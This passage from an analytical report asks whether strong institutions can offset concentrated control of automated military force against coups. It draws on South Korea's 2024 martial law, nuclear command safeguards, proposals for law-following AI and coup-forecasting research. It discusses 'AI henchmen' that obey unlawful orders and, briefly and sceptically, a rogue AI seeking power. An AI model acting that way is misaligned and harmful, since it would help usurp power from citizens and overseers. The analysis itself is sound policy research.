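*Seizing Power* (Singh 2014) compares a coup to a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. The book draws heavily on interviews about coup attempts in Ghana. In Singh's account, most officers want to avoid fighting their own army and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess which side the others will join. Plotters who seize a radio station and announce that they have already won are trying to convince each officer that the others will join the coup, so that he joins too.

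Institutions without weapons can defeat a coup partly because they help officers coordinate. When a parliament votes or a court rules in public, every officer hears the decision and knows that the others have heard it too, so they all have an obvious side to join.

Suppose an army has ten equal units, and each commander will join a coup only if at least four other units do. All ten will join if everyone expects the coup to succeed, and none will if everyone expects it to fail. A ruling by a respected court can make the commanders more likely to expect failure.

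If machines that always obey the plotter replace four of the units, each of the six remaining commanders knows that four units are already on the plotter's side, so all six join. Most of the army is still human and no commander has become less loyal, but the coup can no longer fail for lack of support, as it still could with only three automated units.

The same arithmetic can protect a constitution. If six units are certain to stay out of a coup, perhaps because their machines can't move without parliament's consent, each of the other four commanders can count on at most three allies, so none of the four joins.

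The example weakens the hope that loyal soldiers in a half-automated army would resist a coup, although real commanders differ and some would refuse whatever the others did.

### South Korea's martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, after months of conflict with an opposition that controlled the National Assembly. His decree banned the activities of the Assembly, local councils and political parties. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so lawmakers raced to the chamber before troops could clear it.

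According to the Constitutional Court's judgment (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), Yoon ordered the Army Special Warfare Command and others to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". He also phoned the national police chief six times, and the police closed off the Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in, but others never got inside. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and a few broke windows to enter the main building.

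Several officers slowed the operation down. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the helicopters cross Seoul's airspace because he couldn't get a clear explanation of their purpose. This delayed them by 40 minutes, and they landed at 23:40. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, reported that the declaration was unconstitutional, and the corps sent nobody. The soldiers at the Assembly fired no shots.

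At 01:02, the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. They needed 151 votes, so the motion would have failed if 40 of them had been kept out. The helicopter troops had been there for 82 minutes by then, and would have had about two hours without the colonel's refusals. Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law at 04:30.

Some objections failed. Seven legal officers at the Defense Counterintelligence Command opposed a search of the National Election Commission's servers, but troops still entered the commission's headquarters, took the staff's phones and recorded the computer systems. Other army corps did send soldiers that night.

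In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. It found that the Assembly could vote so promptly only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police". Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, also credits the troops' hesitation, the crowd, the opposition's speed and support from both sides of the Assembly.

A criminal court convicted Yoon of insurrection in February 2026 and sentenced him to life in prison. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the court chose a life sentence over the death penalty partly because the plan was not very sophisticated and there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. A better-prepared plot might therefore have met less hesitation. The Seoul High Court is due to rule on the appeal on 26 January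 2027, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

In two other cases, human refusal came late or not at all. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon, in part because he had used presidential security forces to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). On 4 December an appeals court gave him 23 years for ordering drones into Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*). The Assembly and the public couldn't oppose the drone operation because they didn't know about it.

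The table goes through the main steps and asks what would happen if the president's force needed no soldiers.

| What stopped Yoon | What it depended on | Against automated force |
|---|---|---|
| An officer refused the helicopters airspace | The officer's judgment, and crews who waited for permission | Works only if the aircraft can't fly without clearance |
| Troops held back | Soldiers' doubts about their orders | Fails unless the machines also refuse |
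| Citizens gathered at the Assembly | Soldiers' unwillingness to hurt them | Probably fails if the machines will use force |
| Lawmakers voted | Access to the chamber, and a president who complied | Works only if the machines stand down after the vote |
| Courts removed and convicted him | Police who could arrest him despite his guards | Fails while he still commands a decisive share of force |

Critics of offsetting can rightly point out that every step relied on people who could have acted otherwise. Its defenders can rightly reply that institutions shaped those people. The army employed lawyers to assess orders, and officers had reason to expect that a court would one day examine what they had done. Because South Korea's strong institutions restrained its army through the people in it, a country that replaced those people with machines couldn't assume that the same courts would give the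 same protection, and would have to build some of the rules into the machines.

### Safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states already entrust overwhelming force to a handful of people. Torges describes three types of safeguard that they have developed and that militaries could adapt for AI:

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and on well-protected communications.
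- **Containment** limits the damage if someone compromises part of the network. No single node can reach too much of the force, and the units don't all share one vulnerability.
- **Soundness of command** checks the order itself. More than one party must agree to commit the force, or those lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Yoon's orders to the army were genuine, so authentication would have let them through. Containment would have helped only if its limits had also applied to the president, who could give orders to the army, the police and the intelligence service. Soundness of command is the safeguard that deals directly with a legitimate commander who gives an illegitimate order.

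Leaders resist soundness because it takes away some of a commander's control, and the commander usually has to agree to it. Torges explains that commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which protect their control against hackers and misaligned systems.

US doctrine gives the president authority over nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In 2024 the two countries jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. But giving one person sole launch authority would be consistent with that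 statement, even if that person had seized power in a coup.

An index that gave credit for "nuclear-style safeguards" would have to account for which ones a country had. Strong authentication without a second approver could even help a leader seize power, because it would keep everyone else from interfering with the machines.

Leaders sometimes accept limits. Davidson and colleagues argue that even the most powerful people have reason to support protections against coups if they consider that someone else might end up in control. Some protections, such as technically enforced terms of service, are hard for one person to remove. A legislature has the most leverage when it approves the purchase of AI systems, or just after a scare.

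After South Korea's martial law scare, lawmakers in July 2025 barred soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). This puts soundness of command into law, since the president now needs agreement from someone outside the executive to send them in. Human soldiers could still break the law by obeying the president. Designers of an automated force could make the Speaker's approval a technical condition for entry, which might be more reliable than hoping an officer will hesitate.

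Automation could therefore make some institutions stronger, which is the best answer to the claim that courts and parliaments become irrelevant once machines replace soldiers. This works only if the executive can't change the condition alone, so the Speaker's control over the software matters as much as the wording of the law.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader replacement for human refusal. It warns of "AI henchmen", systems that are loyal to whoever directs them and willing to break the law for them. A human henchman, by contrast, has to worry about prison and may have a conscience. The paper argues that designers should make AI agents obey the law even when their users order them not to, and that the law should give such agents duties of their own.

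Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to put a similar rule in their terms of service for government contracts and in their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. They also recommend that several independent groups test the models, because a written rule is no use if the model doesn't follow it.

Law-following machines would refuse orders less independently than soldiers do, because copies of one model tend to make the same decision. Suppose ten human commanders each have an independent 30% chance of refusing an unlawful order. The chance that at least one refuses is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If all ten units instead run a single model that has a 30% chance of being the kind that refuses, the chance falls to 30%. With models from three suppliers, each with an independent 30% chance, it is 66%. This supports Davidson and colleagues' advice that governments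 buy military AI from several providers.

Variety matters less when a plot can survive a few refusals. If at least four of the ten commanders have to refuse before the plot fails, the chance of stopping it with human commanders is about 35%, hardly better than with the single model. If the single model refuses, all ten units drop out of the plot at once, which seldom happens in human armies.

The main objection to law-following AI is that someone must decide what the law is in a crisis. Yoon invoked a power that the constitution gives the president. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule that he had misused it, and his insurrection case is still on appeal two years later. An AI system at the Assembly would have had about two and a half hours to decide.

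However, the machine would not have had to answer every question that the judges did. The judges had to decide whether the country faced an emergency serious enough for martial law, which depended on disputed facts. It was much clearer that troops could not drag lawmakers out of the chamber, because the constitution gives the Assembly the right to end martial law. Korea Pro's translation shows that the court treated this obstruction as a violation in its own right. A legislature could settle the hardest arguments in advance by writing a short list of acts that automated force must never carry out, starting with preventing the legislature from meeting.

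A list can't cover every case. If the executive's lawyers settle the remaining cases, the machines follow the law as the president reads it. If the manufacturer settles them, a private company gets a veto over the state's use of force. Judges are more independent, but a court would need someone available at all hours, and the designers would have to decide what the machines do until the judge answers. Waiting is the safer default for operations at home, but it could lose a war during an invasion.

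South Koreans are having much the same argument about human soldiers. Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, reports that in November 2025 the defence ministry proposed letting soldiers refuse clearly illegal orders without penalty. Opposition lawmakers feared this could disrupt the chain of command. By February the ministry's proposal was for soldiers to raise objections when the legality of an order was in dispute, and in June the ministry was considering letting them refuse in specific cases after first objecting. If a country that recently relied on such refusals finds it hard to write them into law, writing them into software will be no easier.

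### American rules and the Anthropic ruling

US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets the standard of appropriate human judgment and requires most such weapons to pass a review by senior officials before development and another before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive also requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing, according to The Cipher Brief.

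These rules guard mainly against weapons that malfunction or escape their operators' control, not against a commander who misuses them. The reviewers work for the department, so the directive doesn't require anyone outside the executive to agree.

Anthropic tried to restrain the military from outside through two contractual limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that the company had loosened its other terms for national security work before Pete Hegseth, the secretary who heads the Pentagon, demanded that it allow any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept, and the company refused the day before.

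Judge Lin's August ruling in Anthropic's favour covered only one of the two designations that followed. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Bot Mutiny. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. The ruling applies to the military's own use of Claude and to contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

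"Any lawful use" differs from law-following AI because it leaves the customer to decide what is lawful, at least until a court intervenes. Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses even if the government's lawyers concluded they were lawful. The dispute was therefore partly about who gets to interpret the limits.

The September ruling weakens the case for counting a supplier as an independent party whose agreement the executive needs, since the government can exclude a supplier that refuses. There are also good reasons not to give a company a veto over a country's defence, since that would concentrate control in another place. A legislature could set the same two limits by statute, which would apply them to every supplier.

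### Why loyal machines may disappoint

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that automation will free rulers from unreliable subordinates. They expect a ruler who replaces henchmen with AI to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain it. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later auctioned the empire. The ruler can't judge their technical work, and they can influence what he sees by delaying an alert or adjusting what the system flags.

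Russia's behaviour suggests that governments take this dependence seriously. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages. Monitoring can also provoke resistance from the people it targets. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats being monitored.

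Many autocracies will also have to rent AI from abroad. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 30 June. A usurper who relies on a foreign supplier could lose access at a bad moment, though the supplier's government would gain influence over the country.

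Gunitsky and Schneier's argument gives strong reason to doubt that automated rule would be stable, but weaker reason to expect engineers to protect a democracy. The praetorians replaced emperors with other emperors, and a few engineers could help a usurper as easily as obstruct one. They are also fewer than the soldiers and officials they replace. Engineers who degrade a system over several months may bring down an established dictator, but South Korea's martial law lasted six hours. They can check a seizure of power only if they can stop the machines that night. Gunitsky expects AI to need such staff for the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent researcher who thought AI would soon run itself.

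Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI lets autocrats see far more, but they still need people to do the coercing, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. This limits what surveillance can achieve on its own. Automated force would remove that limit.

Steckler (2026) writes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that a rogue AI could take power for itself only if it wanted power, could defeat or deter armies, and got careless humans to hand it control. Steckler thinks this combination is improbable, partly because armies change slowly. For example, some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command until 2019.

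Steckler, who commanded a company with roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones that militaries call AI-enabled still have pilots, and people have to switch the drones on or load them onto catapults. Those people could also refuse to help a human usurper. For now, they are probably a bigger obstacle to a drone coup than any software safeguard.

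Other points about rogue AI apply less well to coups led by people. Keeping equipment offline and under guard protects it from a hacker but not from the officer who has the keys. People also clearly have the motive, since they have attempted coups many times. And a head of state may deliberately ask for obedient robots, whereas a rogue AI needs humans to be careless.

The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, but its size also matters less in a coup, because troops on another continent may arrive too late to stop a usurper in the capital.

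Steckler argues more broadly that each obstacle a plot faces lowers its chance of success. If it faces five independent obstacles and has a 50% chance of overcoming each, it succeeds about 3% of the time. But a head of government may have already overcome three of them, because he has legal command, access to the capital and a budget. With two obstacles left, the chance is 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why doubts that a rogue AI or an outsider with a laptop could succeed don't automatically apply to a head of government.

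### What would settle it

Defence ministries and parliaments could learn a good deal without waiting for a coup.

The most useful test would be an exercise in which an automated unit receives a plainly unlawful order with its commander's real authorization. A body outside the ministry would have to design the exercise and report the results. If units running different models reliably refused, much of a country's institutional strength would survive automation, and a cap on its vulnerability score would be too harsh. If they obeyed, the cap would be justified for any country in which one office commands enough of them.

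A parliament could also rehearse withdrawing consent. The Speaker would revoke a unit's authorization, and observers would check whether the unit stood down without the minister's help. A vote that takes effect only when the minister passes it on would give little protection against a minister who had joined the plot.

Military auditors could count how many people it takes to arm, launch and supply enough automated force to hold a capital for one night, and how many it takes for a month. A large number for one night would support Steckler's doubts. If the number were small for one night but large for a month, Gunitsky and Schneier could be right that automated rule is fragile, but the danger of a quick seizure would still be high.

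Researchers could record how often an objection or refusal by people who still have a role, such as military lawyers, suppliers and launch crews, changed what the government did, and whether those people kept their jobs or contracts. A country where such objections regularly succeed has working restraints now, but it would still need the first two tests before it replaced the people who object.

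## What past coups and democratic breakdowns show about offsetting

Nobody has yet seized a state with automated force, so this section looks at coups that relied on soldiers and at elected leaders who dismantled democracies from within. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, counts 491 coups and coup attempts in 97 countries between 1950 and September 2023, about half of them successful. Both kinds of case might show whether a country's strengths have generally made up for its weaknesses, and whether they stopped doing so beyond some point.

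### Parallel lines, bends and changing slopes

Suppose a researcher plots the risk of a seizure of power against how widely control is dispersed, with one line for countries with strong institutions and another for countries with weak ones. If the two factors add up, the lines are parallel. If there is a threshold, both lines bend sharply at the same level of dispersal, and they meet there if institutions no longer matter beyond it. If the factors interact, the lines have different slopes. The risks in the table are invented.

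| Pattern | Institutions | Dispersal of 80 | Dispersal of 40 | Dispersal of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Strong | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Additive | Weak | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| Threshold | Strong | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Threshold | Weak | 12% | 12% | 40% |
| Interaction | Strong | 2% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Interaction | Weak | 12% | 24% | 33% |

An interaction between institutions and concentrated control can support offsetting. In the bottom two rows, strong institutions cut the risk by 10 points where control is dispersed and by 27.5 points where it is concentrated, so they help more where the risk is higher. Critics of offsetting expect institutions to lose their effect as control becomes concentrated.

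### The income above which no democracy had fallen

The best-known threshold in this field is a level of income. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and measured income per head in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices. No democracy fell in a country with an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 broke down.

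The risk of breakdown fell steadily as incomes rose toward $6,055, so that figure may not be a true threshold. A democracy with an income under $1,000 had a 12.5% chance of breaking down in any given year, compared with 0.9% for one between $5,001 and $6,000. No democracy broke down above $6,055, but that doesn't prove the risk there was zero. If the 736 years above that income were independent, an annual risk of 0.4% would have produced no breakdowns about one time in twenty. A country that faced that risk for 50 years would have an 18% chance of losing its democracy.

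Richer democracies have since broken down. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021) lists Malaysia in 2014, when income per person was $22,000 in 2011 dollars, and Hungary in 2018, when it was $26,000. One measure of democracy records the breakdown in Malaysia, and two others record the one in Hungary. Prices in the United States roughly doubled between 1985 and 2011, so Hungary was about twice as rich as Argentina had been. An index that treated every democracy above the old line as safe would have missed Hungary's breakdown.

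### The same data on two scales

Przeworski and Limongi also compared years when incomes were growing with years when they were not. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their counts.

| Income per head | Annual risk, income falling or flat | Annual risk, income growing | Extra risk in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 21.7% | 8.2% | 14 | 2.7 |
| $1,001–2,000 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 4 | 1.9 |
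| $2,001–3,000 | 7.3% | 2.8% | 5 | 2.6 |
| $3,001–4,000 | 4.9% | 2.8% | 2 | 1.8 |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.5% | 1.2% | 3 | 3.9 |
| $5,001–7,000 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2 | 4.2 |
| Over $7,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |

An economic crisis adds 14 percentage points of risk in the poorest countries and only two or three in richer ones, so by this measure wealth seems to reduce the effect of a crisis. Measured as a ratio, the effect shows no sign of shrinking as income rises to $7,000. Above $7,000, there were no breakdowns to compare. The ratios in the two table rows just before the $7,000 cutoff are based on two breakdowns each.

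Researchers usually study yes-or-no outcomes with a logistic model, in which each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed number. A factor that triples the odds raises a 10% risk to 25%, but a 1% risk only to about 3%. The same data can therefore show no interaction in a logistic model and a strong interaction in percentage points.

In a logistic model without interactions, strong enough institutions can offset any danger. A finding that a danger adds fewer percentage points of risk in well-governed countries is consistent with such a model, so it doesn't support a cap in the dispute about Country A. Evidence that risk stayed high however much institutions improved would support one.

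### Consolidated democracies

In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008), the political scientist Milan Svolik treats democracies as a mixture of two groups. Consolidated democracies face no risk of reverting to dictatorship, while the rest survive only as long as circumstances favour them. Income, the type of executive and the type of earlier dictatorship affected whether a democracy became consolidated. Among those that had not, only recessions affected when they fell. The effects of recession and consolidation on risk were therefore not additive, because a recession raised the risk only in democracies that had not consolidated.

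An average failure rate can hide a split between consolidated and fragile democracies. Suppose that half of 100 new democracies are consolidated and safe, and each of the others has a 10% chance of failing every year. The failure rate among the surviving democracies falls from 5% in the first year to 2.6% after ten years and 1.1% after twenty, because the fragile ones drop out. It looks as if democracies grow safer with age, although no country's risk has changed.

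*Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2015) tests whether democracies consolidate, meaning that their risk of breakdown undergoes a large, lasting fall at a particular age. Treisman says survival odds improve dramatically at about 20 years. But Svolik finds that new democracies consolidate only against coups, not against takeovers by their own elected leaders.

That difference has grown more important as coups have declined. Treisman classified democratic breakdowns by who carried them out. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, coups account for 44% of breakdowns and incumbents for 49%. In the Freedom House data, which begin in 1972, coups account for 23% and incumbents for 76%. The low coup rate of consolidated democracies is therefore good evidence that strong countries can resist coups, but weaker evidence that they can resist takeovers by incumbents.

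### Whether courts did the protecting

It is also unclear whether institutions kept these countries safe, since strong courts, wealth and a long democratic history usually occur together. Treisman's measure of state capacity correlates with income at 0.86, so their effects are hard to separate. Aleman and Yang conclude that economic and social development protects a democracy best, and that institutional factors influence changes of regime less.

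ECPS's *Professor Stokes*, an interview with the political scientist Susan Stokes, reports that income inequality predicts the recent wave of democratic backsliding better than the classic institutional safeguards do. Treisman found no such link between inequality and outright breakdown, and Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty first century*, describe the evidence from earlier military coups as mixed. Inequality may matter more for gradual decline than for coups. If so, its weight in an index should depend on which kind of failure is being scored.

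*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project at the London School of Economics covering 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, found that stronger judicial constraints on the executive went with a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that ruling groups use the courts as a weapon where power is concentrated. Another possibility is that courts that restrain a president do little to restrain generals. More than 90% of coups happened in non-democracies, so the result is weak evidence about a country with courts as good as A's. It is still a reason not to assume that a higher score for courts lowers the risk on every route.

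### Interactions in coup forecasts

Cebotari and colleagues designed the IMF paper to find nonlinear effects and interactions between predictors. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on data from 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. The model used 55 predictors from one year to forecast coups in the next. Each tree splits countries at cut-off values, so the model can detect a threshold without anyone specifying it.

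The study found that higher income reduces the predicted risk of a coup only up to about $2,500 per person, and faster growth only up to 5 or 6% a year. The risk that follows an earlier coup falls substantially only after about 23 years without another.

Weaknesses also compounded one another. Slow growth raised the predicted risk more in countries that were poor, unequal or undemocratic, and strong growth also lowered it more in those countries. Where the underlying conditions were good, shocks hardly changed the risk. A follow-up paper, *State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), defines fragility by how strongly a country's economic or political system responds to shocks. By that definition, two countries with the same risk today could differ greatly in how well they would withstand the next crisis. The LSE students similarly found that poverty and military spending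 raised the risk most in regimes between democracy and autocracy.

These findings support the case for offsetting, since strong countries withstood shocks that brought down weak ones. But the IMF paper measures each factor's contribution as a change in probability, which tends to be small where the risk is already very low. Some of the pattern could therefore appear even if every shock multiplied the odds of a coup equally everywhere. Cebotari and colleagues also warn that their model shows what predicts coups, not what causes them.

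The forest forecast well on later data, placing nine of ten countries that had coups in the early 2020s among the 25 most at risk and missing only Myanmar. That doesn't show that it needed the interactions. Treisman compared forecasts of democratic breakdowns in 2019 and 2020. A machine-learning model with about 450 variables had put three of the seven electoral democracies that failed, and three of the four liberal democracies, on its lists of the 20 most at risk. Treisman's much simpler models, which multiply a few factors together and include no interactions, identified four of the seven electoral democracies and all four of the liberal ones. Eleven cases are too few to establish which models forecast better, but they give no sign that interactions improve forecasts.

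### Looking for conditions that nothing can replace

Regression estimates what happens on average, so it can miss a condition that nothing else can make up for. Necessary condition analysis, developed by the management scholar Jan Dul, looks for combinations that never occur. If dispersal of control is necessary for safety, no country with low dispersal will be very safe. On a chart with dispersal along the bottom and safety up the side, the upper left corner will be empty. The researcher draws a ceiling line along the edge of the empty space and calculates

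effect size = empty area ÷ total area where cases could fall

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 100, and the ceiling on safety rises in a straight line from 50 at zero dispersal to 100 at a dispersal of 40. The empty triangle above the line covers 1,000 of the 10,000 square units, so the effect size is 0.1, the lowest value that Dul doesn't call small. With this ceiling, a country needs a dispersal score of at least 20 to reach a safety score of 75, no matter how good its courts are.

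Przeworski and Limongi drew an income line of this kind, above which no democracy had broken down. Hungary and Malaysia later became exceptions. When a chart shows no cases of some combination, it can't show whether the combination is impossible or whether few countries have had the chance to reach it.

Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced, compares combinations of conditions. The researcher decides whether each case belongs to sets such as "rich" or "stable", lists every combination with its outcome, and uses logic to find the shortest rule that fits. In fuzzy-set versions, a case can partly belong to a set.

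In the textbook *Configurational Comparative Methods* (2009), Rihoux and De Meur apply the method to 18 European countries between the world wars. Eight democracies survived and ten broke down. The shortest rule they find is that democracy survived where the country was relatively rich and its cabinets were stable. Wealth did not offset unstable cabinets in Germany and Austria, which were rich enough to meet the first condition but whose democracies still broke down. However, Rihoux and De Meur added cabinet stability only after their original conditions failed to separate the survivors from the rest. To get so short a rule, they also had to assume outcomes for combinations of conditions that no country had.

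A similar study supports the other side. According to López and Luna, the political scientist Kurt Weyland (2020) used set theory to study populist leaders and concluded that they destroy democracy only when weak institutions coincide with misfortune, such as a crisis they can exploit. If so, strong institutions are enough to stop populists from destroying democracy, so they completely offset other risks on that route. López and Luna object that institutions rest on social conditions Weyland neglects, including inequality, racial divisions and changing public attitudes. Strong institutions may weaken if those conditions deteriorate.

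Neither method can test what matters most for automated force, which is whether someone could seize power without people's cooperation. Every past usurper, including those who needed only a few dozen soldiers, relied on armed people to obey and others to stand aside. These cases cannot show what happens without that cooperation, even though its presence in all of them makes it look necessary.

### The combination nobody has seen

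Coups in strong democracies are too rare to establish how even human armies behave there. About 92% of the coups in the IMF paper took place in autocracies, which leaves roughly 40 in democracies of any quality since 1950. If 30 strong democracies each faced an annual risk of 0.1%, we would expect about one coup every 33 years. When Treisman added inequality to a model of liberal democracies, there were too few breakdowns to produce an estimate.

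Przeworski and Limongi found only five democracies outside Argentina that fell at incomes above $3,000, so one or two countries can change the result. *Level of Development and Democracy* reports that income is a much weaker predictor of democracy in Latin America than elsewhere, which would be an interaction between income and region. But when Treisman reanalysed a later Latin American study without Argentina and Uruguay, income again appeared to protect democracy.

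Standard coup data also leave out power grabs by the sitting leader, who is best placed to attempt one. The IMF paper counts only attempts to unseat a sitting head of state, so President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea would not count. The LSE model missed both the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil two years later.

Estimates for the richest and oldest democracies therefore depend heavily on the formula. Treisman's estimates of the annual risk of breakdown in the United States range from 0.00002% to 0.6%, a 30,000-fold difference, depending on which measure of democracy the model uses. The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), still calls the risk extremely low. By one of the measures, the US economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the country to face the same risk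 as Chile did in 1972, the year before its coup. No rich, old democracy has had a contraction that large, so the figure depends on the assumption that each lost point of growth multiplies the risk by the same amount everywhere.

Przeworski estimated that the United States would have one democratic breakdown in 1.8 million years, according to Roberts, Bunce and colleagues in *Global Challenges to Democracy*. They doubt such projections because the conditions that stabilised Western democracies after 1945 may no longer hold. A personal blog post, Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, puts the risk between 0.2% and 1% a year, on the grounds that recessions and political upheavals hit many countries at once and leave few independent cases.

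The problem is worse for automated force, because no past case combines strong institutions with concentrated control of machines that can coerce people. Suppose researchers knew the annual risk for the other three combinations. The numbers are invented.

| Institutions | Control dispersed | Control concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 10% |
| Strong | 0.1% | No cases |

If concentration always adds eight percentage points, the missing risk is 8.1%. If it always multiplies the odds by the same number, the risk is about 0.5%. If institutions stop mattering once control is concentrated, the risk is 10%. All three rules fit the three known combinations perfectly, yet the highest answer is about 20 times the lowest. More data on those combinations would not help to choose between the rules.

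Country A belongs in the empty cell. The historical record gives A's defenders reason to believe that a country like it would have survived many of the dangers that destroyed weaker democracies when armies were made up of people. The record doesn't show how much of that protection would remain after automation, so whoever builds the index will have to choose a rule for A on other grounds.

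## Building an index that limits offsetting

Someone building an index can start from a belief about how a person would seize power and look for a formula that expresses it. The three invented countries are useful test cases. Country A scores 95 for institutions, 90 for civic resilience and 10 for dispersal. B scores 65 on all three measures, and C scores 30, 35 and 85.

### Which way the scale runs

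High scores so far have meant less danger, but readers of a vulnerability index will expect them to mean more. Subtracting each score from 100 turns it into a danger score. A then has 5, 10 and 90, B has three scores of 35, and C has 70, 65 and 15.

Whether the builder subtracts before or after combining the scores matters a great deal with a geometric mean, but not at all with an arithmetic mean.

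| How the builder gets a danger total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of danger scores | 35 | 35 | 50 |
| Geometric mean of danger scores | 16.5 | 35 | 40.9 |
| Geometric mean of safety scores, subtracted from 100 | 55.9 | 35 | 55.3 |
| Quadratic mean of danger scores | 52.4 | 35 | 55.8 |
| Highest danger score | 90 | 35 | 70 |

The second row makes A, the most lopsided country, look the safest by a wide margin. A geometric mean is pulled towards the lowest number, which on a danger scale marks the area where a country is safest. Using the formula to stop A's courts from offsetting its drones therefore makes the offsetting stronger than in a plain average. The mistake is easy to miss because the spreadsheet shows no error and B's total is correct.

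Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, give the general rule that a penalty for imbalance should lower the total if higher scores mean an improvement and raise it if higher scores mean things are getting worse. The quadratic mean, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root, raises the total. However, it isn't a mirror image of the geometric mean. It separates A and C by more than three points, while the geometric mean leaves them practically tied. The simplest safeguard is to combine safety scores first and then subtract the result from 100.

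One well-known index takes a geometric mean of danger scores on purpose. The INFORM Risk Index, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops for humanitarian agencies, scores countries from 0 to 10 on three dimensions, with higher scores meaning more risk:

risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

A hypothetical country with frequent earthquakes (9), few vulnerable people (2) and good emergency services (1.5) gets a risk score of 3, compared with an arithmetic mean of 4.2. The formula lets a strength on one dimension offset a danger on another. This is sensible for disasters, because an earthquake becomes a humanitarian crisis only if it strikes vulnerable people who lack the services to cope with it.

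A's score of 16.5 would be defensible if a usurper needed concentrated force, compliant courts and a silent press all at once, which a fault tree would represent with an AND gate. Someone who believes that automated force makes the courts irrelevant rejects that assumption and should never end up with this formula by accident. A quick check is to enter a made-up country with two perfect scores and one terrible one, and see whether the total is as high or low as intended.

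### One dial from averaging to the weakest link

The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means. With three equally weighted scores x, y and z,

total = ((x^p + y^p + z^p) ÷ 3)^(1/p)

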